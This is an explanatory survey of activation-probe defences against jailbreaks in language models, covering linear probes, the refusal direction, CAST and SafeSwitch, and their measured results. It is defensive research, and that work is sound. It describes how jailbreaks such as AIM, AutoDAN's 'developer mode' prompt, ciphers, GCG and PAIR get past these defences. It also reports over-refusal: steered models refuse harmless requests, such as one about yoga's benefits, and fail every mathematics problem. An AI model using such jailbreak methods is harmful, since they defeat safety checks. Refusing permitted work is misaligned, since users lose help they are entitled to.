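# Probe-triggered refusal in language models and its effect on jailbreak success

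## What a probe is, what it can trigger and how the results are measured

Probe-triggered refusal is a way of keeping a language model from helping with harmful requests. A small classifier, called a probe, uses the numbers the model computes internally while handling a request to score how harmful the request looks. If the score is high enough, the system intervenes, for example by stopping the answer or pushing the model's internal state towards declining. Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. A probe adds a check that does not depend on the model declining on its own. Because the model has to compute its internal numbers anyway, a linear probe adds little more than one multiplication of two vectors, whereas a separate safety model has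 to process the whole text again. Research groups have tried the idea on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built versions for Claude and Gemini.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out the arithmetic. Every layer makes two additions to a token's running vector x. The first comes from attention, a step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a small neural network (the MLP) that works on that token alone:

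x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The vector for one token at one layer is that token's activation, which papers also call a hidden state or internal state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, but probes work because training happens to arrange them so that harmful prompts tend to fall in one region of the space and harmless ones in another.

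### Training a probe

The procedure in Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Tsatsos took 450 prompts carrying the label "safe" or "unsafe", ran each through a model, recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens of the prompt. That gives one vector h per prompt. After rescaling the coordinates to comparable sizes, he fitted a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for yes-or-no labels:

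p(harmful) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a single offset. The product w · h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the unsafe prompts and near 0 for the safe ones, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are far more coordinates than prompts. With 4,096 weights and 450 examples, a linear classifier can usually separate its training set perfectly even if the labels are random, so a probe's accuracy is informative only on prompts it was not trained on. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a shallow network but are fitted the same way.

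The probe defines a flat boundary in the space of activations. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. Moving an activation parallel to the boundary does not change its score.

A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports 76% accuracy in shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones, which fits the idea that early layers mostly carry the words themselves and later ones their meaning in context. *TRACE* (2026) describes a common way to choose the layer: train one probe per layer on equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, split the data into five parts, test each probe on the part left out of its training, and keep the layer with the best average. The exact choice matters less than this procedure might suggest, since the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23 when Tsatsos repeated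 his selection on eight different splits of the data.

The choice of token affects what a probe detects. Chat systems wrap the user's words in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the request before the answer begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that harmfulness shows up most clearly at the last token of the instruction. A probe that takes its input a few tokens later may instead detect whether the model is about to refuse. The two signals agree on ordinary harmful requests, but not on the successful jailbreaks a probe is meant to catch, where the request is harmful and the model is not about to refuse. Other probes run throughout the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), averages the scores over tokens so that a single odd value cannot flag a whole exchange.

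The system acts when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression has a natural default threshold at w · h + b = 0, where p is one half. Tsatsos tested his probes at that default on three sets of prompts not used in training. They flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. They also flagged 29% to 42% of borderline prompts, which are harmless requests whose wording or topic resembles that of a harmful one. He then tried the other usual method, setting the threshold at the value that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in his training data. On the new toxic prompts, that threshold caught only 19% to 34%. A threshold depends on the data used to tune it, so a developer who moves a probe to new traffic has to set it again.

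A probe may pick up little more than alarming vocabulary. To check, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone and compared its AUC with that of the probes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Where safe and unsafe prompts shared the same alarming words, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier 0.73. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier, and for one of the four models the difference was within the margin of error. The activations therefore contain some information beyond keywords, though how much depends a good deal on the test.

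### What a probe can trigger

A probe by itself only outputs a number. The system around it can respond in several ways:

- stop the answer, or replace it with a fixed refusal message;
- add a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations, as in CAST, which adds a refusal vector only to prompts that a detector flags;
- switch to a different output layer that developers have trained to refuse;
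- send the exchange to a second, costlier classifier for a proper look, as Anthropic does with Claude;
- hand the request to another model, which answers in place of the first.

Steering and switching the output layer change what the model computes, so they risk making its output worse, or even garbled. The other responses leave the model unchanged and act on its traffic. One of them, a cascade, sends suspicious cases to a second classifier. Because the second classifier clears many of these requests, the probe's flag rate, which is the share of traffic it marks, is not the same as the refusal rate.

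### The refusal direction

The usual steering vector for this purpose comes from Arditi and colleagues, and finding it takes no training in the ordinary sense. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

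This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and template token. They tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that was best at causing refusal when added and preventing it when removed. The best layer and token differ from model to model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports layer 15 and the last template token for Gemma 2 2B, and layer 20 and the eighth token from the end for Qwen 3 8B.

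To steer towards refusal, the system adds the direction to the activation h at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αr

The coefficient α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards compliance. Cheng and colleagues add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. Attention scores determine how much each earlier token matters, and attention then carries information over from those tokens. To study how steering produces a refusal, Cheng and colleagues froze the scores at their unsteered values. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so the vector seems to act mainly through the information that attention carries.

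Because the formula doesn't depend on the request, adding r to every prompt causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When α = 1, adding r moves the mean harmless activation exactly onto the harmful mean, so from that layer on the model processes what looks like a typical harmful request. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the models began refusing the 100 harmless instructions they were given. The steered Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

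Steering a model strongly can also severely damage its other abilities. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steered several open models that they had fine-tuned for safety and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The accuracy of one version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at α = 5 and to zero at α = 10, while that of Gemma-2-9B barely changed. The damage depends heavily on the model, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

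To reduce over-refusal, a gate can apply h′ = h + αr only when the probe's score is above the threshold. Harmless prompts that score below the threshold are then unaffected, and the remaining over-refusal comes from the probe's false positives.

All this assumes that one direction is enough to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested the assumption by extracting one, two, three or five directions from 200 pairs of contrasting examples. They checked whether adding the directions made a model refuse harmless queries, and whether removing them stopped it refusing when it otherwise would. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction had nearly all the effect, and adding more made little difference. Even five directions were not enough to control refusals in general contexts, such as when a model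 declines to compare nuclear fission with fusion because its instructions tell it to decline everything. Removing the five directions barely reduced these refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-3B it did change the model's behaviour, but the text began to lose coherence.

This is mostly encouraging for a defence. A defence needs the safety kind of refusal for harmful requests, and the clearest failures came from trying to remove refusal, which a defence never needs to do. But the evidence is limited to two small models and 50 queries per setting.

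### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

Most results in this field are reported as three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. Interpreting it requires knowing what the requests were, since 95% is excellent on requests for weapon instructions and terrible on requests for recipes. The over-refusal rate is the refusal rate on harmless requests. A defence can reduce attack success to zero by refusing everything, so neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate is very informative alone.

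Attack success also depends on how hard the attackers tried. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks written without reference to the defence. An adaptive attack is developed against that particular defence. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst case. If 2% of those attacks get through, a determined attacker will succeed at least that often, and possibly much more.

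A handful of prompt collections turn up again and again:

- **AdvBench** has 520 harmful instructions, all phrased as commands, and is the set that red-teaming papers reuse most.
- **SORRY-Bench**, from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, has 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics, plus 20 rewordings of each, including slang, misspellings, ciphers and other languages.
- **JailbreakBench** pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics; 18 of the harmful ones come from AdvBench.
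- **XSTest** has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.
- **OR-Bench** collects prompts that sound harmful and are not; its hard subset has 1,319 of them, and a separate toxic subset has 655.
- **WildChat** is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, useful for estimating how a defence treats everyday traffic.

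The borderline prompts come from XSTest and OR-Bench, and over-refusal always looks far worse on them than on WildChat or plain instructions. It is easy to mistakenly compare an XSTest figure from one paper with an everyday-traffic figure from another.

### Why judges disagree

The oldest method of counting refusals is string matching, which marks a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Another uses a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues tried both methods on the same XSTest answers from the original Gemma-2-9B and three versions they had fine-tuned for safety. They trained one version to imitate good answers, one on answers with written-out reasoning, and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method called ORPO.

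| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal by string matching | Over-refusal by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Imitation | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Preference pairs (ORPO) | 31.6% | 0.8% |

A rate of 36% on 250 prompts means the model refused 90 harmless questions, but Llama Guard flags none of those answers. Llama Guard classifies content by whether it is harmful, so it labels a polite refusal to explain how to kill a Python process "safe". This makes it unsuitable for measuring over-refusal.

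The base model's row shows the opposite pattern. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model without instruction training does not use the standard phrases when it refuses, so string matching misses its refusals. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with their argument that Llama Guard cannot detect refusals of harmless prompts, and the 3.2% may reflect something other than refusals.

String matching makes errors even on models that do apologise. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared it with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. When string matching reported a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it found only 53 of the 94 real refusals and missed those worded indirectly. Each missed refusal makes a model look more compliant than it is, and in a study that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, it also inflates the attack's success rate. Chao and colleagues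 found the same problem when they compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. String matching agreed with the experts on 56% of cases and called 64% of the failed or harmless cases jailbreaks. The first Llama Guard made the opposite error, missing 61% of the real jailbreaks. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, both given written judging instructions, agreed with the experts about 90% of the time.

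Later work has mostly moved to judges of that kind. Xie and colleagues define refusal by content, so a response that opens with an apology but then supplies what was asked for counts as fulfilling the request. They count a response as a refusal if it opens with "Sure" and delivers nothing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two judge models from different families because fixed rules work poorly on soft refusals and partial help.

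Better judges still leave room for disagreement. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, held the model outputs fixed and changed only the evaluator. They applied eight evaluators to 1,040 responses to GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The reported attack success rate ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, where a human annotator found 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One evaluator made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, and another reversed the order. The cutoff matters as well: on a single judge's 1-to-5 scores, counting everything from 3 upwards gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. (The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point more than the truth.)

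Large effects are still detectable despite these measurement problems. All eight evaluators ranked an attack that removes the refusal direction from the model far above GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A defence that cuts attack success from 60% to 5% has very probably had a real effect, but a difference of two or three points between papers that use different judges may not be real.

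### Why a small false positive rate is still large

Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so a probe that looks accurate can still stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe catches 95 of those. If the probe has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one harmless request in a hundred, it also stops about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it stops are harmful.

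If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and the detection rate stays the same, the probe still catches 95 harmful requests but stops only about 500 harmless ones, so roughly one stopped request in six is harmful. For a public service, most of the engineering effort goes into reducing the false positive rate. The problem of harmless requests outnumbering harmful ones among those stopped does not show up in benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

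The calculation also treats all harmless requests as alike, although some are more likely to be flagged than others. Suppose one harmless request in a hundred is borderline, and the probe flags 30% of those, close to the lowest rates Tsatsos measured, and 0.05% of the rest. The borderline requests would add about 3,000 false alarms, six times as many as the rest. Most would affect people with good reasons to ask about medicine, security or chemistry.

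A cascade, in which a second, more compute-intensive classifier checks only the requests the probe flags, reduces the number of harmless requests blocked. If the probe has a 1% false positive rate and the second classifier clears 95% of the false alarms, the system blocks about 500 harmless requests instead of 10,000, and the second classifier runs on only about 1% of the traffic. It will probably also clear a few of the 95 harmful requests the probe flagged.

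## CAST: a refusal vector added only to prompts that a detector flags

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) adds a refusal vector to a model's activations only when a detector flags the prompt as harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues at IBM Research and the University of Pennsylvania developed it to avoid the over-refusal caused by steering every prompt. They described it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which they presented at ICLR 2025. CAST leaves the model's weights unchanged, and most of the published experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

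### Extracting the two vectors

At each layer, CAST uses a behaviour vector v to cause refusal and a condition vector c to detect harmful prompts.

To get v, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of mostly short, ordinary requests. They combined each one with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and 100 of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. They ran the pairs through the model and averaged the activations over the tokens of the opening. Both sides of the contrast use the same instructions, so the difference reflects refusing versus complying. Arditi and colleagues instead derived their refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it can mix the topic of a request with the decision to refuse it.

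The condition vector comes from comparing prompts. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 variations on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, 90 for each of the 45 categories in the version they used. They paired each variation with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt.

Both vectors then come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If the two groups lie far apart, that direction runs from one to the other. But PCA ignores the labels, so if the prompts differ more in length or topic than in harmfulness, the direction may follow length or topic instead.

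### How the gate works

When the model runs, CAST changes an activation h as follows:

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v, where s = sim(h, proj_c h)

Here proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, meaning the part of h that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the basic version, f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Since the projection always lies along c, s is simply the cosine of the angle between h and c with its sign dropped:

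s = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

(In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through tanh, a function that caps large values and barely changes small ones.)

A small example with three dimensions, no tanh and θ = 0.5 shows the arithmetic. Let c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. One prompt gives h = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Then h · c = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so s = 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and the gate fires. Another prompt gives h = (2, −1, 2), also of length 3. Its h · c = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so s ≈ 0.13 and the model runs as usual. For the first prompt, the system then steers at later layers. With v = (0, −1, 1) and α = 2, this changes an activation of (1, 3, 0) to (1, 1, 2).

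Lee and colleagues choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. The direction is part of the search because harmful prompts can have either higher or lower values of s than harmless ones, depending on the layer. They score each combination by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. The search uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the resulting threshold is probably too loose for a public service where harmful requests are rare.

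The system checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the system adds αv as the model generates each token of the answer. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the system checks the condition at layer 7 and adds the vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24. Checking once takes little compute, but the system can't detect a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent.

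CAST's gate is a trained linear detector in the sense that its score comes from a dot product with a direction learned from examples, and labelled prompts determine the cutoff. Unlike logistic regression, it does not use the labels to find the direction. Its boundary is a double cone around c, rather than the flat plane of a linear probe, because s does not depend on the length of h or the sign of h · c.

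The thresholds are often very small. The gate in Hermes 2 Pro fires when s is below 0.048, which means the activation is more than about 87 degrees away from the line through c. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with c, well inside the region that triggers refusal. Real activations are not random, but such a gate may well flag a prompt as harmful when it is unlike anything in the gate's training data.

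### Results on plain harmful requests

Lee and colleagues tested seven open models on 450 harmful SORRY-Bench requests and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives refusal rates as harmful / harmless.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
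| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |

Steering every prompt makes most of these models nearly useless, while CAST keeps most of the increase in refusals of harmful requests and raises refusals of harmless ones by at most 6.6 percentage points. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained to refuse, refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought several weakly protected models to about that level, including NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had deliberately removed its ability to refuse.

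These figures depend on both the accuracy of the gate and the strength of the vector, but a rough calculation can separate the two. In Hermes 2 Pro, always-on steering raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 78.7 percentage points, and CAST raised it by 64.0. This implies that the gate fired on about 81% of harmful prompts, assuming the prompts it missed were otherwise typical. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives about 1.5%. In Danube, the vector was the weaker part, since the model refused only 77.1% of harmful requests even with always-on steering.

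The refusal rates on harmful prompts may overstate how well CAST works, for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues describe the test prompts as unseen, but they generated the training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench's own requests, and the 4,050 training prompts are exactly nine for each of its 450 requests. The gate therefore seems to have been tested on the originals of its training examples. Second, they counted a response as a refusal if a classifier marked it as one *or* if it contained any of a list of words, including "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", which could easily appear in a compliant answer to a harmful request. This also inflates the rates measured without steering, so it probably doesn't explain the large gains.

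Lee and colleagues also built narrower detectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. Developers can join these with "or", so that a model refuses if a prompt matches any of them. They can also reverse a detector, so that a model answers health questions, for example, and refuses everything else. The reversed detector worked even on topics absent from its training, such as gambling and malware, because it triggers a refusal for any prompt that does not resemble the chosen category.

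All of these experiments used plain requests. None used a jailbreak.

### Results on jailbreaks

The jailbreak figures come from *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which compares CAST with its own prompt-dependent steering method. The researchers applied seven attacks to 100 harmful questions from AdvBench and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The table shows attack success without and with CAST, counting every response that GPT-4o did not classify as a rejection.

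| Attack | How it disguises the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Fixed prompt telling the model to ignore ethics | 8% → 8% | 75% → 75% | 100% → 9% |
| AutoDAN | Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 52% → 49% | 98% → 73% | 95% → 26% |
| Cipher | Coded text | 100% → 33% | 99% → 67% | 100% → 20% |
| GCG | Optimised string of characters | 42% → 1% | 78% → 4% | 25% → 17% |
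| Jailbroken | Encodings such as Base64 | 25% → 19% | 29% → 9% | 32% → 34% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting of the prompt | 55% → 4% | 81% → 1% | 83% → 63% |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in a task such as editing a table | 72% → 4% | 96% → 0% | 92% → 20% |
| Average | | 51% → 17% | 79% → 33% | 75% → 27% |

CAST reduces average attack success by more than half on every model, but its protection varies by attack. The AIM jailbreak succeeds on Qwen exactly as often with CAST as without it, which suggests that the detector rarely flags it. The refusal vector can also fail when the detector does flag a prompt. In one AutoDAN example, the prompt asked for a normal answer followed by a "developer mode" answer. Under CAST, Qwen apologised in the first and supplied the harmful script in the second.

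These attacks were not developed against CAST. Sheng and colleagues ran an adaptive version of GCG with full access to the defence, but only on other systems. Their work therefore does not show how well CAST would resist an attacker who optimises a prompt to stay on the unflagged side of its threshold.

### The failure on mathematics

The main criticism of CAST is that its gate also fires on mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues gave the same three models 100 competition problems from MATH and 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The models solved 44% to 67% of the MATH problems and 79% to 96% of the GSM8K problems without steering, but all three scored 0% on both sets with CAST.

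To find out why, Sheng and colleagues ran prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and plotted the condition value, the similarity score that the gate compares with its threshold, θ. Harmless, harmful and mathematics prompts have separate distributions. In this set-up the system steers when the value falls below θ, and most of the mathematics prompts do, like the harmful ones. That fits the geometry of a "below θ" gate, which can fire on a prompt because it has little in common with the harmless training examples. It looks like an accidental version of the reversed gate that refuses everything outside one topic.

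The same tendency may explain part of CAST's success against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that use coded text or strings of odd characters are also unlike ordinary instructions, so a gate that fires on unfamiliar text would catch many of them without detecting harmful intent. The published figures don't distinguish this effect from detection of harmful intent.

The zeros probably have another cause besides the misfiring gate. When Sheng and colleagues applied their own refusal vector with no gate, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 37% of the MATH questions and 65% of the GSM8K questions, so CAST's vector or steering strength must also have disrupted the answers more than theirs did. CAST reduced general quality too. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to a wide range of instructions, the steered models won only 25% to 31% of comparisons, against a score of 50% for the unsteered models. When asked to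 summarise the plot of *Breaking Bad*, Llama under CAST produced jumbled refusals.

XSTest, the usual over-refusal test, showed little of this. Compliance with its safe prompts fell by only 2 to 6 points. XSTest measures false alarms on prompts close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, and mathematics prompts are far from that boundary.

### Sensitivity to layer and threshold

The mathematics result counts less against CAST if better settings would have prevented it. Lee and colleagues warn that the method is "highly sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters", meaning the layer, threshold and direction of comparison. Useful thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but from 0.4 to 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr, so a value that works in one model may be useless in another. Lee and colleagues published no general harmfulness settings for any of the three models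 used by Sheng and colleagues, who therefore had no recommended settings to copy.

The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Lee and colleagues say they limited the grid search to the first half of the layers based on experience, although their published setting for Danube is layer 15 of 24. Probes tend to be less accurate in early layers, and a gate there could easily respond to surface features of a mathematics problem, such as its numbers and symbols. Prompt length could also matter, since they caution that averaging over all tokens may introduce a length bias when prompts are long.

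The plot shows that a gate that separates Alpaca instructions from harmful requests can still flag other harmless prompts. It covers only one model and one threshold, so other CAST gates may not fail on mathematics. An obvious remedy is to add mathematics problems to the harmless examples and repeat the search, though another unfamiliar kind of prompt could cause the same problem.

A second group found CAST unreliable even without mathematics. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, ran it on six models and five categories of harm, using the data that Lee and colleagues had made for their narrower gates. For crime planning, the refusal rates on harmful / harmless prompts were:

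| Model | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% / 25.0% | 81.8% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.4% / 48.6% | 65.4% / 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.2% / 47.2% | 41.2% / 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.2% / 49.6% | 79.4% / 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.0% / 22.2% | 77.0% / 3.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.2% / 68.0% | 78.4% / 19.4% |

In Llama-3.2-1B, CAST's rates are identical to those of always-on steering, so the gate was apparently open for every or nearly every prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gate missed many harmful requests, and the model refused only 9.8% of sexual requests under CAST. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, however, the gate worked about as well as Lee and colleagues reported for their own models.

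Kasliwal and colleagues were also comparing CAST with their own method, and they ran each experiment with a single random seed. They tuned all the methods to refuse harmful prompts at similar rates. CAST's original grid search also penalises false alarms, so some of the over-refusal may come from their tuning. In their best result, Llama-3.1-8B with the crime gate refused only 1.8% of harmless prompts, but Sheng and colleagues found that a general harmfulness gate in the same model fired on most mathematics problems. The two gates differ, but a low false alarm rate on Alpaca-style instructions is weak evidence of how CAST will treat other harmless requests.

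## SafeSwitch: a probe that switches on an output layer trained to refuse

CAST's gate scores a prompt once, by how harmful it looks, and then steers the activations towards refusal. SafeSwitch also predicts whether the model is about to comply. When it predicts a harmful answer, it swaps the output layer for one trained to refuse, rather than steering the activations. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

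Han and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in February 2025 and the fifth in September, and published it at the language-processing conference EMNLP that November. The main results did not change, but the headline claim became slightly weaker. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), an earlier version, reports a cut in harmful outputs of "over 80%", while the latest version reports "approximately 80%".

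### Two probes and their product

A harmful answer requires a harmful request and a model that goes along with it. SafeSwitch has one probe for each condition and multiplies their outputs:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful instruction) × p(model complies)

If the product exceeds 0.5, the system switches to the new output layer, which Han and colleagues call the refusal head. Suppose the first probe scores a request 0.9. If the second scores it 0.7, the product is 0.63 and the system switches. If the second scores it 0.3, the product is 0.27 and the system keeps the original output layer, because the model will probably refuse by itself.

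The rule is stricter than a threshold of 0.5 suggests. If both probes output 0.7, each condition is estimated to be more likely than not, but the product is 0.49, so the refusal layer stays off.

Han and colleagues split the task in two after plotting activations from Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions. They fitted one line to separate safe requests from unsafe ones, and another to separate requests the model answered from those it refused. In the deeper layers the two lines were close to perpendicular, so which side of one line a request fell on was little help in predicting its side of the other. This is weak evidence, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a 4,096-number activation. Better evidence for the split is that, on Llama, the pair of probes scored at least 4 F1 points higher than a single probe trained to predict harmful answers directly.

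Each probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, or about 262,000 weights for Llama. Probe size had little effect in a test of the single-probe design, where a linear probe reached an F1 of 84.2, the 64-unit network 85.4, and much larger networks at most 86.2.

For the training data, Han and colleagues started with the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one as a safe prompt with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party. They added some questions from a reading-comprehension set, which brought the total to 11,000 instructions, and kept a fifth of them for evaluation. To get the compliance labels, they ran the instructions through each model and used a judge model to classify whether it had complied.

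The rewriting stops a probe from relying on sentence structure, but the probe can still rely on vocabulary, since poison and dessert are easy to tell apart by the words alone. Han and colleagues considered requiring closer pairs but decided against it because GPT-4o struggled with finer distinctions of safety. This probably explains some of the false alarms described below.

### Why the compliance probe waits for three tokens

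Both probes work before the model has written anything. With activations from the last token of the prompt, probes on the last few layers of Llama reach F1 scores above 85%. The compliance probe became more accurate after the model had written a few tokens, because opening words such as "I can't help" or "Here's how to" make it much clearer whether the model will comply.

The harmfulness probe was less accurate when it read activations after the model had started answering. A request's harmfulness depends only on the request, but the model's activations increasingly reflect the answer as it writes. SafeSwitch can therefore take the harmfulness score from the end of the prompt and the compliance score from a few tokens into the answer. With three tokens, this combination gave F1 scores above 87% on all four models.

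Delaying the probe's reading further improves results little. Han and colleagues fitted a curve of F1 against the amount of computation before the reading, and it levels off at 87 to 91 depending on the model. Going from three tokens to five barely improved the full system and made it worse on some benchmarks. Waiting for three tokens adds almost no computation on harmless requests, because the model continues its answer from those tokens.

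### The refusal head

The output layer is a matrix T with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final activation h gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. SafeSwitch has a second matrix of the same shape, T_R:

next-token probabilities = softmax(T_R h) if p(harmful answer) > 0.5, and softmax(T h) otherwise

To train T_R, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals for unsafe instructions, each with a detailed reason. They then fine-tuned a copy of the output layer to produce those refusals and froze everything else. The layer holds about 6% of a model's parameters. (The earlier version describes T_R as an addition to T and the latest as a replacement, but a trained addition and a trained replacement can represent the same layer.)

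The refusal head changes only the choice of next token, not the activations that led to it. Its effect builds up because each generated token becomes part of the model's input. Once "I must decline" is in the text, those words influence every later activation, and both the head and the layers below it make a continued refusal more likely. SafeSwitch does not require choosing a steering strength, which caused trouble for CAST, but it does require training and storing a new matrix for each model.

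### The gate against the always-on head

Han and colleagues also ran the refusal head on every request. SafeSwitch uses the same head, so any difference between the two comes from the gate. Their third comparison was a safety prompt that warns the model the request is likely to be unsafe and tells it to refuse anything harmful and explain why.

The first number in each cell below is the share of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests the model complied with, where lower is better. The second is the score on XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, where higher means less over-refusal.

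| Model | No method | Safety prompt | Refusal head always on | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
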